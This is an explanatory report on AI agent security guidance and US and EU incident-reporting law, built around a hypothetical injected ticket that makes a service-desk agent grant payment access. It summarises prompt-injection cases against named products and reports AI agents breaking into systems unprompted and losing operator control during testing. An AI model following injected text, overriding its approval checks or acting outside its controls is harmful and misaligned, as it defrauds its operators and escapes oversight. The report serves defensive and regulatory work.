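| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | A claimant's record changes, and staff can't explain why |

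An administrator could use the list to check for gaps, but a single fault can fall into more than one category. The purchasing agent scenario involves accountability as well as privilege, because the agent's activity looks normal in the audit log. The deleted firewall logs are also partly a privilege problem, since an agent that installs patches doesn't need permission to delete logs.

To control privileges, the agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key that isn't in it. Credentials for powerful actions should exist only while the agent needs them, and a central service should check each request when the agent makes it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If one agent delegates work to another without prior approval, the delegation should expire, and a record should show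 who granted what. In Costello's attack on Now Assist, such a record would at least have shown how a request from a categorising agent led to access to a confidential ticket.

The agencies also want a system's designers or operators, not its agents, to decide in advance which actions need human approval, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely the harm is and whether the action is reversible. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete a log. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This gives less protection if all the agents use the same model and read the same ticket, since one injection may work on all of them.

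The agencies' most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Neither service desk would qualify as it stands, because resetting a caseworker's password can give access to every record the caseworker can see, and group changes can give access to the payment system.

The rest of the guidance is more permissive. It explains how to supervise high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies may expect many organisations to ignore the limit, or they may see it as a starting point. They recommend beginning with low-risk tasks and gradually adding access and autonomy. Until standards mature, they would prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency. For either desk, that could mean an agent sorts tickets and drafts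 replies for some months before it can reset passwords.

They also suggest asking whether the task needs an agent. An organisation might simplify or abolish a repetitive process instead of automating it. Much of the service desk's work is a good candidate. For example, an ordinary self-service page can verify an employee and reset her password without a language model, so it isn't exposed to prompt injection.

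### NIST's work on agent identity and security controls

The guidance relies heavily on giving agents identities, but the standards for doing so are incomplete. In January 2026, NIST asked for public comments on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February it published a concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's questions for the public was how to prevent prompt injection and limit its effects, according to NIST's announcement (2026).

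Many companies commented on the identity paper, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), which summarises the replies to the January request, found agreement that NIST's existing digital identity rules are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. Several respondents sell identity products, so they have a commercial interest in supporting agent identities, though that doesn't make them wrong.

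In August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST described the mistakes they were seeing. People share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who copies them, and sometimes leave the keys in configuration files or logs. Some agents exist for only a few minutes but hold credentials that last much longer. Fisher and Galluzzo also warned that an agent may ask its user for a password during a task and then impersonate the user.

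Some partial remedies exist or are in development. One binds a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Another, called transaction tokens, would carry information about the original request from one agent or service to the next, with permissions that narrow as the work is passed along. In the payment example, where a user asks only for a summary of her invoices and a second agent pays one of them, the payment service could refuse if the token recorded the original request. Transaction tokens would not help if the agency's agent had legitimate authority to edit a claimant's record and an injected ticket supplied the wrong income.

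NIST followed this on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The identity project is still at an early stage. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis. The centre has not yet decided whether to build a working demonstration, although Identiverse's conference programme described one as planned. The "SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order directed federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

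Public bodies have a particular need for a shared way to identify AI agents. A benefits agency may need to check a claimant's income with the tax authority, which needs to know whose agent is asking and on whose behalf. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An insurer has a similar problem with brokers and repairers, but it can set the terms on which they connect to its systems.

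NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies use. An overlay selects and adjusts controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, proposes separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. So far the project has released only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). A federal agency that wants to secure a service-desk agent this winter will have to adapt the general controls itself. The insurer can use the same catalogue but doesn't have to wait for an overlay or follow one.

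*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) has limited relevance to hijacked agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls, but excludes actions directed by "any adversarial source". The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government service on its own initiative could therefore count, while a service-desk agent that followed a stranger's ticket and opened the payments group would not.

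## What private companies must report

The main laws that require companies to report cyber incidents don't mention prompt injection. Whether a company has to report an event depends on how much harm it did, what data it affected or which sector the company works in. A company therefore has to find out what an injected instruction changed before it can tell whether it must report the event. Each law has a reporting trigger, which is the legal definition an event must meet, and a reporting clock, which is the time allowed and when that time starts.

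Suppose a broker's ticket to an insurer contains an injected instruction, and overnight the insurer's service-desk agent follows it and adds the broker's account to the payments group. The agent uses its own valid credentials and a permission it holds. A technician notices in the morning and removes the account before anyone has used it, so no money moves and no data leaves. The insurer is listed on a US stock exchange and sells policies in the European Union.

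### Whether the change was unauthorised

Many reporting triggers apply only if something was "unauthorised". The insurer's lawyers could argue that the change was authorised because the agent had permission to make it. They might cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had looked up a number plate in a database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason.

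However, the sergeant had his own right to use the database, while the broker had no right to decide who could release payments. Valid credentials don't prove authorization either, since a thief with a stolen password also has them. A closer comparison is a technician tricked by a caller into making the same change. CISA, the US cyber security agency, appears to regard such tricks as cyber incidents. Its new reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved social engineering, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

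The argument that the change was unauthorised therefore seems stronger. But the laws are worded differently, and some don't require an event to be unauthorised.

### The US rules

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05, for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material | Four business days from that determination | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | In force since December 2023 |
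| State breach-notification laws | Usually, someone acquires certain personal data without authorisation | Often 30 to 60 days, or "without unreasonable delay" | The people affected, and often the state attorney general | In force in all 50 states |
| State insurance data security laws | Unauthorised access to an insurer's systems, or their disruption or misuse | Typically 72 hours from determining that it happened | The state insurance regulator | In force in more than 20 states |
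| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonably believing the incident happened; 24 hours from the payment | CISA, in confidence | Waiting for a final rule |

### Listed companies and Form 8-K

US listed companies use Form 8-K to announce news that investors need quickly. Under Item 1.05, a cybersecurity incident is an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems or information. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) said that it generally considers an accidental occurrence unauthorised, even without confirmed malicious activity. A stranger's deliberate manipulation of an agent should therefore probably count as unauthorised too.

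The overnight change probably counts as a cybersecurity incident, even though nobody used the broker's new access. The SEC's definition covers jeopardy as well as harm, and the SEC refused when many commenters asked it to limit the definition to actual harm. The insurer could still argue that the change differs from the SEC's example, in which customer data was accidentally exposed to people with no right to see it.

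The insurer would still have nothing to file unless the incident was material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. One account that a technician removed before anyone used it almost certainly isn't material. The incident could be material if the insurer discovered that its agent had opened the payments group to dozens of outsiders over several months. The SEC counts related occurrences together, and it expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and customer relationships as well as the money lost.

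The insurer couldn't avoid the rule by blaming its vendor. The definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by outsourcing all its technology.

The four-day deadline runs from the day the company decides that an incident is material, not the day it discovers the incident. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing to protect national security or public safety. The rule does little about incidents that nobody has noticed. The SEC cites Audit Analytics figures that in 2021 companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and another 80 to disclose it. Changes made by a hijacked agent could take even longer to discover if they look routine.

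Even when a company files, readers may not learn that prompt injection was the cause. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. It might only need to report "unauthorised changes to internal access controls". Counts of hijacked agents based on these filings would probably be too low.

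A company can also disclose an incident voluntarily. Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to use an item of Form 8-K other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01, for incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet determined (Gerding, 2024). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

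Companies still used both routes in 2026. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells access to SEC filings, describes a July filing in which Amgen reported the exposure of patients' health information and proprietary data as material. Upbound Group used Item 8.01 for incidents it judged immaterial and promised to reassess them if the facts changed.

The SEC may revise or rescind Item 1.05. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited suggestions for cutting immaterial disclosures from Regulation S-K, the rules on what companies must tell investors (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and four other groups asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. An earlier petition made the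 same request (SEC, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*).

As a fallback, the associations proposed defining an incident by its impact, as US banking regulators do. Under that definition, the overnight group change would probably not count as an incident. This would make little difference to the insurer's duty to file, because the event was already immaterial.

### State laws

State breach-notification laws mostly protect specific kinds of personal data, such as a name combined with a Social Security number. California's law applies when someone acquires such data without authorisation, while Florida's also covers unauthorised access. California and New York give companies 30 days to tell the people affected, and Texas gives them 60.

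The overnight change probably triggers none of these laws, because the broker's account didn't open any payment records, though it could have. The insurer would need reliable logs to show this, especially in a state where access alone triggers the law.

California also exempts data that an "employee or agent" of a company acquires in good faith for the company's purposes. The legislature presumably meant people and firms that act for the company, not software. The insurer might claim this exemption for data that its hijacked AI agent looked up, but looking up data on the broker's instructions hardly serves the insurer's purposes.

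Insurers also face stricter state laws, based on a model law that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in 2017. The model law defines a cybersecurity event as one that results in unauthorised access to an information system, or in its disruption or misuse. "Misuse" describes a hijacked agent well, because it doesn't require the broker to have signed in to anything. Some states also require that the event be likely to cause material harm, which would probably excuse the insurer from reporting. Elsewhere, the insurer may have to report the overnight change to its regulator within about 72 hours, even though it has nothing to report to shareholders.

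### CIRCIA

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 so that the government would learn of attacks on critical infrastructure sooner. The law will require a covered organisation to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties begin only on the dates that CISA sets in a final rule.

CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, Mascellino reports. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text isn't public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, says it is unclear how far CISA changed its proposal.

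In the proposal, CISA defines a cyber incident as something that actually jeopardises systems or information "without lawful authority". The overnight change probably meets both this definition and the SEC's. The broker caused the change and had no lawful authority to edit groups, although the insurer could point out that the agent did.

The incident must also be "substantial", and here the insurer has a much better argument for not reporting. CISA proposed four kinds of impact, any one of which would be enough:

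- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations
- a disruption of the organisation's ability to do business
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, other service provider or supply chain

The first three impacts don't fit a single group change that a technician reversed by morning. The fourth is the most likely to cause a dispute because it doesn't require substantial harm. The insurer's agent may run on a vendor's cloud service, but a broker who sends a malicious ticket hasn't compromised that vendor. If an attacker had planted the instruction in an update to the agent, as happened to Amazon Q Developer, the fourth impact might apply even if there was little damage.

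CISA's proposal excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the system owner's request. The insurer could therefore hire testers to hijack its agent without having to report each successful attack.

The U.S. Code exempts CIRCIA reports from freedom-of-information requests, so they will be much less public than SEC filings. The Code also lets CISA subpoena a company that doesn't adequately answer a request for information within 72 hours, but this power doesn't extend to state and local governments.

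A company that already reports substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time may not have to report it to CISA too, but only if CISA and that agency have signed an agreement. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

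Companies can already report incidents to CISA voluntarily. On the form CISA introduced on 9 November, they state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A hijacked agent doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories. The form also describes attacks using MITRE's ATT&CK framework, which is separate from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CISA may therefore receive reports of hijacked agents under several labels.

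### The EU rules

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from becoming aware of it | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | In force since 2018 |
| NIS2, a directive on cyber security | A significant incident at a covered organisation | A warning within 24 hours of awareness, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that | The national incident response team or regulator | In force through national laws |
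| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness, with later reports | The financial regulator | In force since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident, in a vendor's product | A warning within 24 hours of awareness and a fuller notice within 72 hours, then a final report | The national response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
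| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days from awareness at most, or 2 or 10 days in the gravest cases | The market surveillance authority | Tied to the delayed rules for high-risk systems |

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can therefore happen without data leaving the company. An account's group membership is information about the person who holds the account, so the agent arguably altered personal data by changing it. A security system that lets a stranger choose who can release payments has failed, so the insurer would have a weak argument if it said that its security worked as designed because the directory accepted a valid request.

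The insurer still might not have to notify anyone. It must record every breach internally, but it doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A change that a technician reversed before anyone used it probably falls under this exception. The risk would be much greater if the agent had edited a policyholder's bank details or medical history, even if nobody outside the company saw the data.

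NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone acted without authorisation. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The directive doesn't cover insurance as a sector, but it may cover an insurer's technology suppliers. For cloud and managed service providers, EU rules set the threshold for financial loss at €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Successful unauthorised access that appears malicious can also count as significant if it could cause severe disruption.

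NIS2 also covers central government bodies, and regional ones if disrupting their services could significantly affect society or the economy. Each country can choose whether to add local governments. The directive leaves out parliaments, courts and central banks, along with public bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement. Countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't reported full adoption.

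DORA applies directly to insurers and is probably the EU law most likely to require a report of the overnight change. An incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses, or meets at least two other thresholds. One of these is a cost above €100,000. "Data losses" includes damage to the integrity of data, so altering data can count even if none is stolen.

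The insurer could argue from the word "access" that it need not report the incident, because the broker never entered its systems and the agent that did had permission. But the broker acted maliciously and, for a few hours, had an account with access to payments, which many insurers would classify as a critical function. A cautious insurer would probably report the incident, because it has little time to decide and can reclassify it later if it proves less serious.

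### When several clocks run at once

Suppose the technician doesn't notice until Monday, and over the weekend the broker's account releases enough false payments to halt the insurer's claims service. The insurer discovers this at 9 am. By 11 am it has classified the incident as major and reasonably believes it meets CIRCIA's definition. On Wednesday it decides the incident is material to shareholders.

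| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notice | Monday, 11 am | Monday, 3 pm |
| GDPR | Monday, 9 am | Thursday, 9 am |
| CIRCIA, if in force | Monday, 11 am | Thursday, 11 am |
| Form 8-K | Wednesday | The following Tuesday |

The financial regulator could therefore hear about the attack eight days before investors do. The first notice would also be due before the insurer had much time to find out which ticket misled the agent. This is another reason to log the text an agent reads.

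In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. It would let companies send reports under several laws through one portal. Companies would have to report a breach under the GDPR only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The NIS2 and DORA deadlines would not change. The 72-hour rule applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt the GDPR change.

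### Laws written for AI

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers are those who develop the systems or sell them under their own name. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must first tell the provider and then others, including the relevant authority.

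The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not agents that reset passwords. If the insurer also let the agent decide what a customer pays for health cover, the agent could become a high-risk system, and a group change that disrupted those decisions might need closer examination. The overnight change to the payments group would still not cause a serious incident.

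The rules for high-risk systems on the list were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 under a separate part of the digital omnibus. Article 73 has little practical effect until these rules apply, because they determine which systems are high-risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as do some cases in which a model deceives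 its developer to get around controls.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

Neither state law covers the insurer, which only deploys a model that someone else trained. The model's developer wouldn't have to report the overnight change either, because no one was hurt, the model didn't deceive its developer, and a wrongly changed payments group falls far short of what the laws treat as a catastrophe. Whether the change was unauthorised matters little under these laws, because SB 53 applies that idea mainly to access to a model's weights. An ordinary company will therefore find very little about its duties in AI laws, and the data, financial and cyber security laws are a better place to start.

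### What vendors must disclose

A deployer often depends on its vendor to tell it that something is wrong. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for an insurer must tell the insurer about a breach without undue delay. DORA also requires the insurer's contracts to guarantee the vendor's help in an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The insurer remains responsible for reporting to the authorities. Under CIRCIA, a company can have a third party file its report, but the company likewise remains responsible.

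These duties mostly concern incidents, but a vendor can know of a serious flaw before any incident occurs. No general US law requires the vendor to make such a flaw public. Anthropic, Google and GitHub issued no public advisory about the flaws Aonan Guan found in their coding agents.

Vendors have some good reasons not to publish an advisory when they fix a flaw. An advisory helps attackers find the flaw, and customers with automatic updates may not need to do anything. But a customer who has locked the software to an old version needs to know that the version is unsafe. Without an advisory, customers also have no reason to search their logs for attacks that happened before the fix.

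The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but it would not have required vendors to report Guan's findings when he published them. A vendor must report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. From 11 December 2027, vendors must also publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, though they can wait until users have had a chance to install it. The law mostly excludes services that run entirely on a vendor's servers unless they form part of a product, so it won't cover some agents.

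It is also unclear what counts as a vulnerability when every model can sometimes be hijacked. The law's definition includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that an attacker could exploit, which seems to cover a model's tendency to follow injected text. GitHub called Guan's finding an "architectural limitation", but that wouldn't obviously put it outside the definition.

But if the definition covers every successful injection, a vendor might have to report each malicious ticket that gets through at any of its customers, and the authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. A narrower reading would limit the duty to flaws that the vendor can fix in its product, such as Copilot's ability to turn off its own approval prompts. The vendor might then not have to report the overnight change, because the insurer chose to grant the excess permission. The law doesn't require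 the vendor to show that the change was "unauthorised" as such, but an exploit counts only if it happened without the system owner's permission, and the insurer gave permission to the agent, not to the broker.

The Cline case would be easier to classify. Someone published an altered package with a stolen token, and an incident counts as severe under the law if it could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems. The attack happened in February 2026, seven months before the reporting duties began. If it happened today, and Cline supplied the tool commercially in the EU, Cline would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it. It would also have to tell the affected users.

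### Lawsuits after the event

A company can be sued over an incident it had no duty to report. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which no outsider had hijacked the agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply whether or not a company had to report the incident. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company's public assurances about its safeguards were misleading.

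Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

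SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report losing control of a model if nobody is hurt and none of the law's other conditions apply. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The office had to use subpoenas to ask about them, and says it received little beyond public material and redacted messages.

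The insurer is unlikely to face a public nuisance claim over one group change, but the allegation about misleading assurances is more relevant to it. If it tells policyholders that outsiders can't manipulate its agent, and a broker's ticket then gets the agent to open the payments group, that promise could cause more legal trouble than the incident itself.

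## What public bodies and their contractors must report

Mascellino reports that, as of November 2026, only US federal civilian agencies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, which encouraged everyone else to do so. This duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the main law on the security of federal information. Companies usually have to report an incident because of the harm it did or the data it affected, but FISMA also covers much smaller events, including some in which no data leaves the agency.

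Suppose the benefits agency is a federal civilian agency. An employer who sends it wage records through an online account submits a ticket with an injected instruction. Overnight, the service-desk agent follows the instruction and adds the employer's account to the group that can release benefit payments. As at the insurer, the agent's credentials are valid, and a technician removes the account from the group in the morning before anyone has used its new access.

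### What FISMA counts as an incident

Under FISMA, an event is an incident if it "actually or imminently" jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system (U.S. Code, 2020). It is also an incident if it violates the law or the organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, or poses an imminent threat of such a violation.

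The wording about jeopardy resembles the definitions that apply to companies, but the wording about security policies has no equivalent in the SEC's rule or in CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure. The policy wording doesn't require harm, lost data or an unauthorised user, so an employee with a valid account can cause an incident just by breaking the agency's rules.

### The reporting clocks

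The White House's budget office, OMB, normally issues new FISMA guidance every year. The most recent is *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), which the Biden administration released in its last week. In July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement, and a Federal Privacy Council list compiled after November 2025 still included the 2025 guidance. For ordinary incidents, the guidance refers agencies to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in 2017.

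| Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that may have compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | 1 hour after the agency's top-level security or IT team identifies it | CISA |
| A suspicious event that the agency can't explain | Reportable once the agency has investigated for 72 hours | CISA |
| A major incident | 1 hour after the agency determines that it is major | CISA and OMB |
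| A major incident | 7 days after the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred | Congress and the agency's inspector general |
| A major incident that is also a breach of personal information | 30 days after the agency discovers the breach | Congress, as a further report |

The one-hour deadline starts when the agency's security centre identifies an incident, which can be hours after someone first notices a problem. If the technician finds the strange group change at 8 am and the security centre identifies it as an incident at noon, the report is due at 1 pm. If the technician assumes that a colleague made a mistake and reverses the change, the security centre may never hear of it.

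Agencies can take a long time to identify an intrusion. Staff detected suspicious activity on a Homeland Security information network around mid-to-late May this year but twice ruled it a false positive before confirming a breach, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*. The 72-hour rule is meant to catch events that agencies can't explain, but it doesn't help when an agency reaches the wrong explanation and closes the case. A hijacked AI agent's changes could easily lead to that mistake because they look routine.

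The agency doesn't need to know the cause to report within the hour. CISA asks for best estimates of the impact, the number of systems and records affected, and the time needed to recover. The agency can later report which ticket misled its agent. CISA moved cause analysis to the end of the process so that agencies would report sooner.

CISA's one-hour reporting deadline applies only to civilian agencies, and OMB's guidance excludes national security systems. The Pentagon handles incidents through its own chain of command.

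### Major incidents

Under the U.S. Code, OMB defines what counts as a major incident. Under Young's OMB guidance, an incident is major if it is likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. A breach of personal information is major if misuse of the information would be likely to cause such harm.

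An agency must also declare a major incident if someone, without authorisation, modifies, deletes, removes or gains access to the personal information of at least 100,000 people. An attacker who used an agent to change 100,000 claimants' bank details would therefore cause a major incident even if no data left the agency.

The guidance defines an unauthorised modification as one made "without authorization or in excess of authorized access". An agency could argue that a hijacked agent with permission to edit every claimant's record didn't exceed its access. This argument has the same weakness as the insurer's, because the outsider who chose the edits had no authority over any of the records. It would also achieve little, because edits that stopped thousands of people's benefits would probably be a major incident for the harm alone.

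The agency decides whether an incident is major, though CISA can suggest that it is. The seven days for reporting to Congress don't start until the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that the incident is major, and officials may be slow to reach a conclusion that obliges them to explain themselves.

Few incidents reach this level. Federal agencies reported 32,211 incidents in the 2023 fiscal year and classed 11 of them as major.

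### Whether the agency must report the overnight change

The overnight change is very probably an incident under FISMA. For a few hours an outsider's account could release payments, which jeopardised the payment system even though nobody used the account. The employer who caused the change had no lawful authority to change groups, although the agency could point out that its agent did.

The agency would still have to consider the wording about security policies. Federal security controls call for an agency to specify who may belong to each group and to follow its own procedures when changing accounts. If those procedures require a manager to approve new members of the payments group, the agent violated them even though its credentials were valid.

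It is less clear whether the incident must be reported if the agency's written policy lets the agent decide who joins a group, because the agent might have followed the policy while making a very bad decision. An agency with vague rules for its agents could therefore have fewer policy violations to report than a more careful agency. Before an agency gives an agent write access, it would be better to write down what the agent may do and whose approval it needs.

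Even if the change is an incident, CISA's one-hour rule may not apply. The rule is narrower than FISMA's definition of an incident because it covers only incidents in which confidentiality, integrity or availability is "potentially compromised". If the agency finds that an incident, such as a breach of policy, affected none of the three, it doesn't have to report it within an hour but may report it voluntarily.

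The agency would have trouble using this exception. FISMA describes integrity as guarding against improper modification of information, and the list of people who could release payments was wrong all night. The word "potentially" also makes it hard for the agency to rely on the fact that nobody used the account. A cautious agency would report the change to CISA within an hour of its security centre identifying it.

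The change might also count as a breach of personal information. OMB's 2017 policy on breaches includes cases where an unauthorised person "potentially accesses" it. If members of the payments group can see claimants' names and bank details, the employer potentially had access to them. The agency would then have to assess the risk to those claimants and decide whether to notify them.

The change probably isn't a major incident. The threshold of 100,000 people applies only to actual access, and a payments group that nobody misused is unlikely to cause demonstrable harm to the country. However, the guidance defines unauthorised access as "gaining without permission logical or physical access" to federal information or systems. Read literally, this means the employer gained access when the agent changed the group, even if nobody signed in. The agency would need logs showing that the account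 opened no records, and even then some lawyers might advise it to tell Congress.

The insurer and the agency could therefore have quite different reporting duties after identical incidents. The insurer would have no reason to file a Form 8-K, and in the US it might have to tell only its state insurance regulator. The agency would probably have to report to CISA that day.

### CISA's new form

CISA proposed its new web form in January 2025 as a replacement for the old one, and introduced it on 9 November 2026. A draft of the form's questions, *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, describes the categories in more detail than CISA's announcement does. The final form may differ, but the draft lets people reporting an incident select several of the following types.

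| Type in the draft | CISA's examples | How well it fits a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Ransomware | Poorly, unless the agent ran malicious code |
| Human or technology errors | System misconfiguration | Covers the excess permission but not the attacker |
| Hacking | Password cracking, SQL injection | Partly, although the attacker didn't break into the system |
| Social engineering | Phishing | Well, if it can include deceiving a model |
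| Misuse of assets, or "insider threats" | Privilege abuse | Covers the misuse of a trusted account, but suggests a disloyal employee |
| Other | The reporter describes the incident | Well |

None of these types mentions AI. The best choice is probably "social engineering" together with "other", with the words "prompt injection" in the written summary. Otherwise, a CISA analyst who wanted to count hijacked agents would have to guess which phishing reports involved one. A separate box for incidents involving an AI agent would solve most of the problem.

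The draft lets reporters choose from private, state and local, foreign and civil society organisations, but not federal agencies. Those have their own list of attack types in CISA's 2017 guidelines, which suits AI agents no better. "Email/Phishing" could cover an instruction that arrived by email. "Improper Usage" covers an authorised user who breaks the organisation's rules, which would fit the service-desk agent if software can be a user, and "Other" covers everything else.

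An agency's choice of label used to affect its reporting deadline. Under the older *Federal Incident Reporting Guidelines*, agencies reported improper usage only weekly, so an agency that blamed a hijacked AI agent's own account could have waited days. CISA's current guidelines set a one-hour deadline for all reportable incidents, however the agency labels them.

The guidelines also list categories for reporting what happened to the affected information, including exposed personal data, stolen credentials and destroyed systems. None clearly covers information that someone altered and left in place, so there is no obvious category for a wrong entry in a working system, the most typical result of hijacking an agent with write access.

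### Contractors

Federal agencies often hire contractors to run their systems, and FISMA covers those systems too. If a contractor ran the benefits agency's service desk, the agency would still have to report the overnight change. But the agency can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so the contract has to require the contractor to report incidents to the agency.

Contract rules vary between departments. *Definitions*, part of the Department of Homeland Security's contract rules, uses FISMA's definition of an incident, which includes violations of security policy. Contractors must report most incidents to the department within eight hours of discovery, or within one hour if personal information is involved.

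The Defense Department requires its contractors to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. The rules cover actions through a computer network that have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a contractor's system that holds certain defence information, or on the information itself. The overnight change would probably qualify if it happened on one of these systems. The contractor must also preserve images of affected systems for 90 days in case the department wants to examine them.

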